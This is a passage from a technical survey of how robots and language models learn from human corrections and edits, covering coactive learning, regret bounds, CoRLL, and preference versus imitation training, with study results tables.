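| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its responses were easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its responses were not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences in the last two rows were not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the robot would sometimes "fall into another mode" and do the task correctly.

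The study supports the assumption that a push carries information about what a person wants, since a robot that learned from pushes did better than one that ignored them. But the test was easy, because the researchers chose the preferences and showed participants the desired path beforehand. The robot also had only one weight to learn in each task, so it could not attribute a push to the wrong feature.

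### When a push changes too much

When several weights are unknown, the robot has to work out which changes the person intended. Someone who pushes a cup down towards the table will probably tilt it too, and the update treats the tilt as intended, just as it treated the loss of smoothness in the example of the knife at the checkout.

One remedy is to assume that each push is meant to correct only one feature. The robot puts the features on a common scale, finds the one that the push changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. The person can correct another feature a moment later. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* introduced this idea. The Center for Human-Compatible AI announced the paper in March 2018 in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*.

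Losey and colleagues first tested updating only one weight per push in simulation. A simulated person wanted the robot to carry coffee closer to the table but tended to pull the cup towards themselves by mistake. On average, this person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps when each push updated all the weights, and during 3.56 when each push updated only one. With a simulated person who made no mistakes, the two methods behaved identically.

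They then asked 12 people, 11 of them with technical backgrounds, to teach a real arm with both methods. In one task, the arm carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One weight at a time was better |
| Final error in the cup's angle | One weight at a time was better | One weight at a time was better |
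| Final error in height | All weights at once was better | One weight at a time was better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one weight at a time | Fewer with one weight at a time |

Participants also felt they had to undo fewer mistakes when the robot updated one weight at a time. But their corrections took no less time or force, so the benefit was mainly in what the robot had learned by the end.

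The knife example shows why the results could be mixed. The user's first correction changed distance by 0.5 and smoothness by −0.2. If the robot updates only the weight on distance, its weights become (0.5, 0), and it no longer prefers the jerky trajectory at the narrow counter, because the two trajectories there now have equal scores. If the robot shows the jerky one and the user corrects it, the weights become (0.5, 0.5). Trajectories B and C at the first counter then tie, whereas with the full updates the robot correctly preferred C. By ignoring the loss of smoothness in the first correction, the robot discards evidence that this user would accept a less smooth trajectory in return for more distance.

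The proof of the regret guarantee also no longer applies when the robot updates only one weight. Suppose the robot's weights are (1, 2) and a push changes the features by (0.6, −0.4). The whole change lowers the robot's score by 0.2, as the proof requires, but the change in the first feature alone raises it by 0.6. Such updates can make the weights grow faster than the proof allows, so the evidence for updating one weight comes from experiments.

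### Keeping track of what is uncertain

Another approach lets the robot learn from every change but tracks its uncertainty about each weight. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of a laptop beside a table. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop, which also moves it away from the table. The preference perceptron then lowers its score for paths over either one, although the person may not mind the arm crossing the table.

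Losey and O'Malley replace the step size with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. The gain is a matrix, so the robot can take longer steps for weights whose estimates are more uncertain. For example, if there is only one weight and it is initially as uncertain as the correction, the gain is 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third.

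The robot can use its uncertainty in two ways. During teaching, it can choose a starting position, or the layout of a simulated room, where it expects the next correction to be most informative. It can choose in advance because the expected reduction in uncertainty does not depend on what the person does. After teaching, it can avoid anything it is unsure about, such as the table. Losey and O'Malley report that the robot learned faster in their simulations when it tracked its uncertainty.

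However, the filter now treats a correction as an attempt at the best trajectory rather than merely an improvement. To calculate the gain, Losey and O'Malley assume that the person misses the best trajectory only through random error. If someone deliberately moves the arm only part of the way, the filter will infer a weaker preference than the person has. Losey and O'Malley ran simulations with biased feedback to check that the filter still worked when its assumptions failed.

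Neither approach helps if the person is correcting something that no feature measures, such as the tilt of a coffee mug when the robot's only feature is distance from the table. The safeguard from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* keeps the robot from learning something false about the table from such a push, but the robot still tilts the mug.

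### A complete demonstration as an improvement

*An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for a seven-joint Franka arm based on coactive learning. After the robot carries out its plan, the user guides the arm through the entire movement, so the system doesn't have to guess a trajectory from a push. The robot then updates its weights using the difference in features between its trajectory and the user's.

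This should be easier than giving a full demonstration because the robot uses only the gripper's path and speed, so the user need not worry about the arm's posture. Users can also demonstrate the path and the speed separately. The path features are the gripper's height above the table, its distance from an obstacle, and the side on which it passes the obstacle. To keep planning simple, the robot varies a single waypoint between the start and the goal and draws a smooth curve through it.

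Fourteen people, six of whom had used robot arms before, taught the robot to move tomatoes around an obstacle. In the first experiment, they chose their own preferences, unlike the participants at Berkeley. They handled the arm for an average of 16.5 seconds before they were satisfied. This figure is not comparable with the Baxter users' 5.5 minutes per task, which included time spent watching proposals. Most gave one demonstration in the first scenario and needed no further corrections when the start, goal or obstacle changed.

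In the second experiment, all participants had the same three preferences: to stay high, to stay far from the obstacle, and to pass it on the robot's side. Avaei and colleagues trained the robot in one scenario and compared its trajectories in all three scenarios with the participants' demonstrations. For each scenario, they also made two dummy trajectories that ignored one of the preferences.

| Scenario | Distance from start to goal | Error of the robot's path | Errors of the two dummies |
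|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 m | 14% of that distance | 24% and 27% |
| 2 | 0.74 m | 20% | 26% and 39% |
| 3 | 0.88 m | 17% | 30% and 23% |

The average error was about 15 centimetres in all three scenarios. Avaei and colleagues concluded that the method does slightly worse over short distances, but the error percentages differ because the distances do. An error of 15 centimetres could matter next to a person, but participants rated the robot's trajectories clearly higher than the dummy trajectories.

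The study supports the idea that people can improve a robot's trajectory by guiding it, and that the robot can apply the improvement elsewhere. It does not show how much of the gap each demonstration closed. The user study also included no other learning method, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the coactive update and how much from a small set of well-chosen features.

### People expect more of a good robot

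All these methods assume that people's feedback doesn't depend on what the robot has done before. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the robot's behaviour changes how people correct it. Sixty people each supervised 64 attempts by a robot arm to place coloured shapes in matching holes. They believed that the robot was learning from them, but it followed planned movements throughout.

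The robot's plan would have succeeded in 25 percent of attempts for half of the participants and in 75 percent for the other half. The researchers also varied how legible the movements were. A legible movement exaggerates its direction so that an observer can tell early which hole the robot is heading for. Some participants saw legible movements, some saw direct ones, and some saw movements that hid the goal.

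| | Robot usually fails | Robot usually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |

When movements were legible or direct, people corrected the competent robot earlier than the weaker one. With legible movements, 16 percent of the path remained when they stepped in, compared with 4 percent for the weaker robot. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Legibility had no significant effect on whether people corrected the right attempts, but with only ten people in each of the six groups, the study could have missed an effect.

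These results cast some doubt on the coactive assumption, mainly at the start of training. People are most likely to leave a failure uncorrected when the robot fails often, as an untrained robot does. They also missed more corrections in the first half of the session. Each missed correction adds slack, just as the tired user does by changing nothing. An unnecessary correction is less harmful, because the person still moves the shape towards a correct hole.

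The rates also affect what a robot can conclude when nobody corrects it. With the weaker robot, an average participant would have left about 21 of the 64 attempts alone, and about five of those, roughly a quarter, were going to fail. With the better robot, the share would have been about 1 percent. Wang and colleagues give these shares as 4.1 and 7.1 percent and advise against treating a lack of correction as approval when the robot is competent. Their figures do not seem to fit the rates in the table, which suggest that a lack of correction is a much less reliable sign of approval with the weaker robot. The preference perceptron avoids this problem because it does not change its weights when the user does nothing.

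The study also measured how hard people pushed. Harder pushes tended to be more precise corrections, but the relationship was weak. This gives little support to a method in which a harder push changes the weights more.

### What the moment of a correction reveals

People choose when to step in as well as how to move the arm. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (February 2026), Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald used 3,585 corrections from 120 people on the same shape-placing task. They trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would correct a movement. Its inputs were seven features, including how directly the arm was heading for the goal, how steadily it moved, and how efficient its path was.

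The network predicted corrections better with all seven features than with efficiency alone. This is evidence against the usual model, in which people intervene simply because the robot's trajectory has become too inefficient. An observer may be reassured by a steady, direct movement even if another path would be slightly better, and may correct an odd-looking movement that doesn't need it. Efficiency still mattered, because the predictions generally became worse without it.

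The researchers also tested whether the timing of a correction helps a robot predict where the person wants to take the gripper. At the start of a correction, the robot can detect where the person has taken hold of it and which way they are moving it. Adding the timing made its predictions more accurate for corrections in the first 90 percent of the movement, but less accurate when the test included later corrections. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because by then the gripper was usually very close to the right hole.

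So timing can help a robot respond sooner, but here it gave the robot no more information about the goal than the finished correction did. The results do not show whether the corrections were improvements, although the gripper's final position suggests that most were.

Only 6.5 percent of the corrections came in the first 70 percent of the movement. People may wait because they want to be sure the robot is failing. Late pushes limit the benefit of learning during a task because they leave little of the movement to improve. The robot can still use the new weights next time.

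### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes a different way to avoid unintended changes. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the objects around it until the movement is acceptable. Since the arm's path and posture stay the same, the correction can only be about how the objects are arranged.

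The earlier example with a cup of water shows the advantage. If the user moves the arm from the direct path to the detour, the share of waypoints above the laptop falls by 0.3, but the path becomes 0.4 metres longer. A preference perceptron that starts from zero then gives path length a positive weight, as if the user liked long paths. If the user moves the laptop out of the way instead, the path length stays the same, and the robot learns only about the laptop.

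In the feature-teaching method of Bobu and colleagues, a user guides the arm from a bad position to a good one, and a network learns a new feature from the recording. Ngui and colleagues extended the method to recordings in which an object moves. Their simplest network uses the position of each object relative to the gripper, so moving a laptop to the right has the same effect as moving the gripper to the left.

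In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop, and the robot was supposed to avoid only the laptop. None of the networks learned which object to avoid from recordings of the arm moving away. The network with relative positions learned a feature close to the correct one from recordings of the laptop moving away. Two more complex networks, which also account for how the objects are placed relative to one another, marked too large an area as dangerous.

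Another test covered a preference for avoiding the laptop when the robot carries an open cup but not when it carries a closed one. The test used only arm movements. The researchers added recordings with the closed cup in which every position was equally acceptable. The more complex networks learned almost perfectly that position did not matter with the closed cup. The original method could not learn this because it received no information about the cup.

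An edit must still be an improvement, but now the same trajectory must be better in the edited scene than in the original. The regret guarantee does not cover this case, because the robot proposes the best trajectory for the original scene, and that trajectory could score higher in the edited scene under the robot's current weights.

Ngui and colleagues made all the recordings themselves, so the results are little evidence yet of how people would use the method. Users would need a virtual version of the room for anything they cannot or should not move, such as a wall or a cup of hot coffee. The researchers built such a system and plan a user study.

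### Several comparisons from one correction

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) draw many comparisons from each correction, whereas the preference perceptron draws only one. They used 876 corrections from the dataset of 120 people, excluding those made in the last tenth of the movement.

Some comparisons are between the corrected movement and the part of the robot's plan that it replaced. The program can compare the two as a whole, or divide each into 30 points and compare them point by point. Other comparisons use the robot's movement before the person stepped in. One version assumes that this movement became steadily worse until the correction, so each moment was better than the next. Another assumes that it improved up to some point and then became worse.

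Wang and Fitzgerald trained a program on each set of comparisons to assign a value to the robot's behaviour at every moment. They then tested how well these values identified the hole the person was aiming for, using a divergence that is zero for a perfect match, and how accurately the values predicted the time left before a correction. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Comparisons used | Goal, weighted sum | Goal, neural network | Error in predicted time, neural network |
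|---|---|---|---|
| Correction and plan, as a whole | 1.70 | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Correction and plan, point by point | 1.57 | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline before the correction | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Rise and then decline | 2.57 | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The point-by-point comparisons were best for finding the goal, and assuming a steady decline was best for predicting the time of the correction. Combining the two worked well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data.

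This is some of the better evidence that a correction is a local improvement. The comparisons assume only that the corrected movement is better than the one it replaced, and they were enough to find the goal quite accurately, although the program's training also used the true position of each goal. The comparisons from before the correction also assume that the robot's behaviour kept getting worse, which will not be true of every movement.

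The weighted sums did much worse than the neural networks, even though both used the same features. A weighted sum may therefore be too simple to capture how people judged these movements from moment to moment, although a different set of features could narrow the gap. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is unclear whether doing so would reduce how often people have to correct it.

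## Training neural networks on improved outputs

The Cornell group stopped using the weighted sum of fixed features a year after introducing the TPP. Their new system, PlanIt, also learned from a simpler kind of feedback than improved trajectories.

### PlanIt: labels from many users

*PlanIt* (Jain, Das and colleagues, 2014) describes a website where people watched short videos of a simulated PR2 moving through furnished rooms and marked parts of each video as good, neutral or bad. The website gathered labels for 2,500 trajectories in 122 bedrooms and living rooms, whereas the group had collected coactive feedback in only a few settings because it takes longer to give. The labels were weaker feedback, however, because users neither showed the robot a better path nor explained what was wrong.

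The model estimates how much a path disturbs six activities, such as watching television or working at a desk. Each waypoint t has a cost:

cost of t = the sum, over the activities a in the room, of η_a × Ψ_a(t)

Ψ_a(t) is high where the robot would disturb activity a, and η_a is the probability that a label is about that activity. The cost of a path is the product of its waypoints' costs. For watching television, Ψ_a is the product of three curves. One depends on the robot's direction from the person, one on its direction from the television, and one on where it crosses the line between them. The whole model has 30 parameters.

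Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over waypoints, but each term is still the logarithm of a sum, and most of the parameters are inside the curves. The result cannot be written as a weighted sum of a fixed list of features.

The program fits the parameters that best explain where the segments labelled bad lie. Because the activity behind each label is unknown, the program alternates between estimating it and refitting the curves. Suppose a waypoint blocks one person's view of the television and lies behind another person who is working. If the current curves give penalties of 0.6 for watching and 0.2 for working, and both activities are equally likely, the program attributes 75 percent of the label to watching and 25 percent to working. It then refits the curves using these shares and repeats both steps.

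The table gives the share of pairs in which each method assigned the better path a higher cost than the worse one. None of the methods had been trained on any of the rooms.

| Method | Bedrooms | Living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Random costs | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Staying far from objects | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Hand-written rules about disturbing activities | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| TPP | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| PlanIt, trained on the same kind of room | 0.32 | 0.19 |
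| PlanIt, trained on the other kind of room | 0.27 | 0.17 |

PlanIt clearly beat the TPP in living rooms. In bedrooms, the differences between PlanIt, the TPP and the hand-written rules were small compared with the standard errors of about 0.04. The TPP had also trained on fewer rooms, with features designed for carrying objects. The results support collecting feedback from many people, but they do not show that a label is more useful than an improved trajectory.

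The group also collected labels for videos of a robot handling a knife near a person. The model learned that people want the knife to point away from them and to stay especially far from their faces.

PlanIt has no regret guarantee. Its users do not return an improved output, and its training may settle on suboptimal parameters.

### Where the regret proof fails

The preference perceptron's proof relies on the score being a weighted sum of features, which makes the user's gains add up in the learner's final weights. In a neural network, the same change to the weights can affect the score differently at different times, so the gains no longer add up this way.

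The proof also requires the learner to propose the highest-scoring output, which is impossible to find for text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens.

Tucker and colleagues removed the need for a weighted sum. Let h(x, y) be any learned score. When h ranks the proposal y at least as high as the improvement ȳ, define the pair loss as U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y). When h ranks ȳ higher, the pair loss is minus that amount. If the learner always proposes the highest-scoring output,

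average regret ≤ (total pair loss) / (αT) + (average slack) / α

The proof relies on the proposal having the highest score. This means h never ranks ȳ above it, so the pair loss is exactly the user's gain. By the definition of informativeness, the regret is at most the sum of the gain and the slack, divided by α.

The theorem therefore does little more than rearrange that definition, but it is useful because it shows that a learner needs a method of learning from pairs in which its ranking mistakes lose less and less utility. For weighted sums, the perceptron keeps the total pair loss below 2R‖w*‖√T, which gives the earlier bound. Tucker and colleagues do not expect a similar formula for deep networks.

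The theorem still requires exact maximisation, meaning that the model must output the text that h scores highest. Suppose a draft is worth 0.60 and the user's edit 0.88, but h already scores the edit higher. The pair loss is then −0.28, although the user gained 0.28, so the bound on total regret would need an extra 0.56/α to cover that round. The user still receives the worse text in such a round, although Tucker and colleagues point out that the model merely learns little from the edit, since it already ranks the two texts correctly.

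### CoRLL step by step

The algorithm that Tucker and colleagues built, CoRLL, treats a user's edit of machine-written text as an improved output. It scores texts by comparing two language models. One is the model in training, which gives text y the probability π(y|x) after prompt x. The other is a fixed reference model, which gives it the probability π₀(y|x). The score is

h(x, y) = β × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

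where β is a positive constant. A text scores highly if training has made it more probable. This score comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training language models on comparisons.

1. The model samples k texts for the prompt.
2. It proposes the one with the highest score.
3. The user edits the proposal.
4. The program stores the draft and the edited text as a pair.
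5. After collecting a batch of pairs, typically 64, the program takes one gradient step to increase log σ(h(x, ȳ) − h(x, y)) over the batch, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The last step is closely related to the preference perceptron. If h were a weighted sum, the gradient for one pair would be σ(−w · Δ) × Δ. The proposal has the highest score, so w · Δ cannot be positive, and the learner would make the perceptron's update scaled by a factor between one half and one. Repeating the perceptron's proof shows that this scaling would at most double the regret bound, provided the user never made an output worse. In a neural network, the difference between the gradients of the two scores replaces Δ. This difference depends on the current weights, so the proof no longer works.

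### How much weak edits taught the model

Tucker and colleagues tested CoRLL with simulated users. For each task, they trained an expert language model. This expert supplied the improvements, and its DPO score served as the hidden utility. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts, and one with 13 billion learned to be a helpful assistant.

In one form of feedback, the expert wrote five texts and returned the one with the smallest improvement over the draft. In another, it rewrote only the last 5 or 10 tokens of a draft summary, or the last 10 or 20 of an assistant's draft answer. The model's utility rose with every form of feedback, even when the expert changed only five tokens. The model may well learn more from real edits, because people would probably change the worst words rather than just the last ones.

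The researchers compared the smallest-improvement feedback with ordinary preference pairs, in which the model wrote both texts and the expert's score was used to rank them. They then had GPT-4 compare each trained model with the model before training.

| Task and feedback | GPT-4 preferred the trained model | GPT-4 found the trained model closer to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, small improvements | 67% | 85% |
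| Summaries, small improvements with errors | 67% | 83% |
| Summaries, ordinary pairs | 56% | 75% |
| Assistant, small improvements | 59% | 92% |
| Assistant, small improvements with errors | 59% | 87% |
| Assistant, ordinary pairs | 54% | 83% |

In the rows with errors, the expert returned its best attempt even when all five were worse than the draft. This happened more often as the model improved, in over 35 percent of rounds for summaries and over 45 percent for the assistant. The errors did surprisingly little harm, probably because most occurred when the draft was already good. Each one then reduced utility only slightly, as when a user slightly spoils a nearly perfect trajectory.

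Smaller experiments on writing positive film reviews varied the quality of the feedback. The model learned faster with a higher α, but even at α = 0.1 it did about as well as with ordinary pairs. Proposing the best of three samples worked better than proposing a single sample, and choosing from nine added little. To save computation, the experiments with the larger models used only one sample, without searching for the highest-scoring text, so the theorem's condition could fail in any round.

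The percentages in the table come from whole texts written by the expert, and the researchers published no such comparison for edits. The hidden utility also had the same mathematical form as the learner's score, which may have made it easier to learn than a real person's preferences.

### An edit compared with two drafts

An ordinary pair can contain only texts the model already writes. If one in a hundred of the model's samples is good, about 2 percent of pairs will include a good text, but an editor may write a good text in the first round.

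An edited text also has more in common with its original than two separately written drafts have with each other. A language model computes a text's probability one token at a time, so the tokens before the first change contribute equally to both scores and cancel out. If the user changes only the last five tokens, the comparison depends only on those five, much as moving one waypoint leaves the rest of a trajectory unchanged. Separate drafts may differ in nearly every word, and the program cannot identify which differences mattered to the annotator.

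Choosing between two texts takes less work than editing one. But people who use a writing assistant edit its drafts anyway, while developers usually have to pay annotators to compare texts. A drawback of relying on edits is that a user who accepts a draft unchanged provides no comparison, whereas an annotator provides one for every pair.

### A preference, a correct answer or a cost

Misra and colleagues derived a bound for each of the three ways to learn from an edit, treating it as a preference, a correct answer to imitate, or a cost. Their benchmark is an ideal model whose outputs need little editing and that does not differ too much from the original model.

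The bound for imitation includes an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose users turn any draft into the best text with a probability of at least γ. One round of editing then reduces the distance between the distribution of texts and the ideal by at least a fraction γ. If γ is 0.3 and the original distance is 0.5, the edited texts are at most 0.35 away. A program that imitates the edited texts perfectly will be as far from the ideal as they are.

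When the program treats edits as preferences, its error can approach zero, and the bound does not depend on γ. The number of edits it needs depends on how well the pairs of original and edited texts cover the differences between possible models. Learning from the cost can also bring the error to zero. It needs fewer edits if the original model produces texts close to the ideal ones and the cost is a simple function of the text.

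Imitation therefore works best when users fully correct the draft. Training on preferences works best when users only partly improve the draft but the preference pairs cover enough cases. The edit cost is most useful when users only partly improve the draft and the pairs cover too few cases, but a simple formula predicts how much people will edit.

Imitation can overcome its limit if the program repeatedly trains on the edited texts and collects edits of its new drafts. In the example, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.35, then to about 0.25, and so on. Without assuming a weighted sum, Misra and colleagues prove that the program's total regret relative to the ideal model grows roughly as √T. However, the program has to know γ and find the best-fitting model in every round. The proof also relies on an assumption about how users choose between texts.

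The researchers tested learning from imitation and from preferences on summaries and emails, with a language model acting as the user. The simulated user had hidden preferences for each type of source article, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. A strong user edited each draft to satisfy all of them, while a weak user chose only some to satisfy each time. The researchers trained models on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, then tested them on 200 new tasks, always with a strong user.

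The table gives the average amount of editing in the test, relative to the length of the draft. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
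| Choosing a model during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did better with strong users' edits, and preferences beat imitation with weak users' edits. But with strong users' summaries, the model trained on preferences needed more editing than the untrained one. The models trained on preferences, alone or in the combined objective, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetitions before testing, but this instability may explain some of the poor results.

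The method in the last row tries the three trained models on the user and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the least editing. At worst, it fell 0.16 short of the best method, the same as the combined objective, compared with 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for preferences. The pattern was similar when a different language model played the user.

Misra and colleagues did not train a model on the cost, because the method they had analysed was too hard to implement. They used the cost only to help choose among the finished models.

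### Neural robots and their corrected motions

A neural robot policy is a network that turns camera images and the arm's position directly into the next few movements, without using hand-built features or ranking sampled trajectories. Since 2025, several groups have trained such policies on the robot's own motions paired with a person's corrections.

*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts preference training from language models to vision-language-action models, which take written instructions as well as images. This is difficult partly because a robot often cannot undo a movement and try again from the same situation. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) leaves the robot's network unchanged and uses the preference pairs to train a second network, which steers the first as it generates a movement.

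*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tests its method in simulation, mainly on driving. The screen shows the car's predicted path, and the person takes over if it looks dangerous. The program then assumes that the person's action would also be better than the car's at the next few points on that path, so one correction provides several pairs of better and worse actions. After 10,000 training steps, the car completed 76 percent of test drives, compared with 46 percent for the best competing method. The person had controlled the car for about 2,900 of those steps, compared with 4,900 for the competing method.

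The program also imitated the person's actions. In tests with a simulated expert, the car succeeded 81 percent of the time with both kinds of training, 42 percent with imitation alone and 4 percent with preferences alone. Training on preferences depends only on the difference between two actions' scores, so it can make both actions less probable. Imitation counteracts this, which may also be why combining the two helped so much with the summaries.

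Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a real robot arm in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds, overlaid on the real workspace. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes control before the arm follows it. While the operator is in control, the network still makes a new plan every half second but does not move the arm. Each plan that the operator rejects is paired with what the arm actually does over the next 1.5 seconds.

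Both motions start from the same situation, as in coactive learning. However, the program's only evidence that the operator rejected a plan is that the operator kept control. The preferred motion can also include some of the robot's movements after the operator lets go.

After five episodes with corrections, the researchers trained the network on these pairs and the original demonstrations. They compared the result with HG-DAgger, an established method that imitates corrections. Its operators watched the arm without a preview and stepped in when something went wrong or seemed about to. Across four tasks and several amounts of initial training, the average success rate was 70 percent with the new method and 44 percent with HG-DAgger. With a vision-language-action model on three of the tasks, the averages were 77 and 58 percent.

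Both the timing of the corrections and the training method differ in this comparison. Further tests, with the fewest initial demonstrations, separated their effects. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 25 attempts. "Mixed" means two episodes with the preview and three without.

| Corrections | Training | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without preview | Imitation | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 37 |
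| Without preview | Preferences | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 31 |
| With preview | Imitation | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| With preview | Preferences | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 | 54 |
| Mixed | Imitation | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 | 52 |
| Mixed | Preferences | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Training on preferences helped only when all the corrections came from the preview. Without the preview, it did slightly worse than imitation, and with mixed corrections it failed badly, for reasons Jiang and colleagues do not explain. Imitating the mixed corrections worked nearly as well as the new method, so it is unclear whether training on preferences is better than the best form of imitation. With only 25 attempts, differences of 10 or even 20 points on a single task could easily be due to chance.

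### Does any guarantee remain?

Jiang and colleagues give no regret bound. Their robot does not search for its highest-scoring motion, and it trains only once, after all the corrections, so it produces no sequence of improving proposals that a regret bound could cover. Cai, Peng and Zhou prove a bound, but it compares the trained policy with the person rather than with the best possible behaviour. The gap between policy and person depends on how well training fits the pairs, how often the assumed preferences are wrong, and how well the pairs cover the situations the robot will encounter. Applying each correction to more of the predicted path covers more situations but makes the assumed preferences less accurate.

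*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a guarantee that does not require the reward to be a weighted sum. The learner starts with a finite set of possible reward functions and reweights them after every demonstration. Even if the demonstrations are imperfect, total regret grows at most in proportion to √(T log M), where M is the number of reward functions. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) shows that a learner allowed two or more answers per round can keep its regret below a limit that hardly depends on T.

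These results are hard to apply to neural networks because the set of possible functions is so large. A fairly small network with a million 16-bit weights can represent up to 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ functions, a number whose logarithm is about 11 million. Ignoring constant factors, the √(T log M) bound would become informative only after about 11 million demonstrations.
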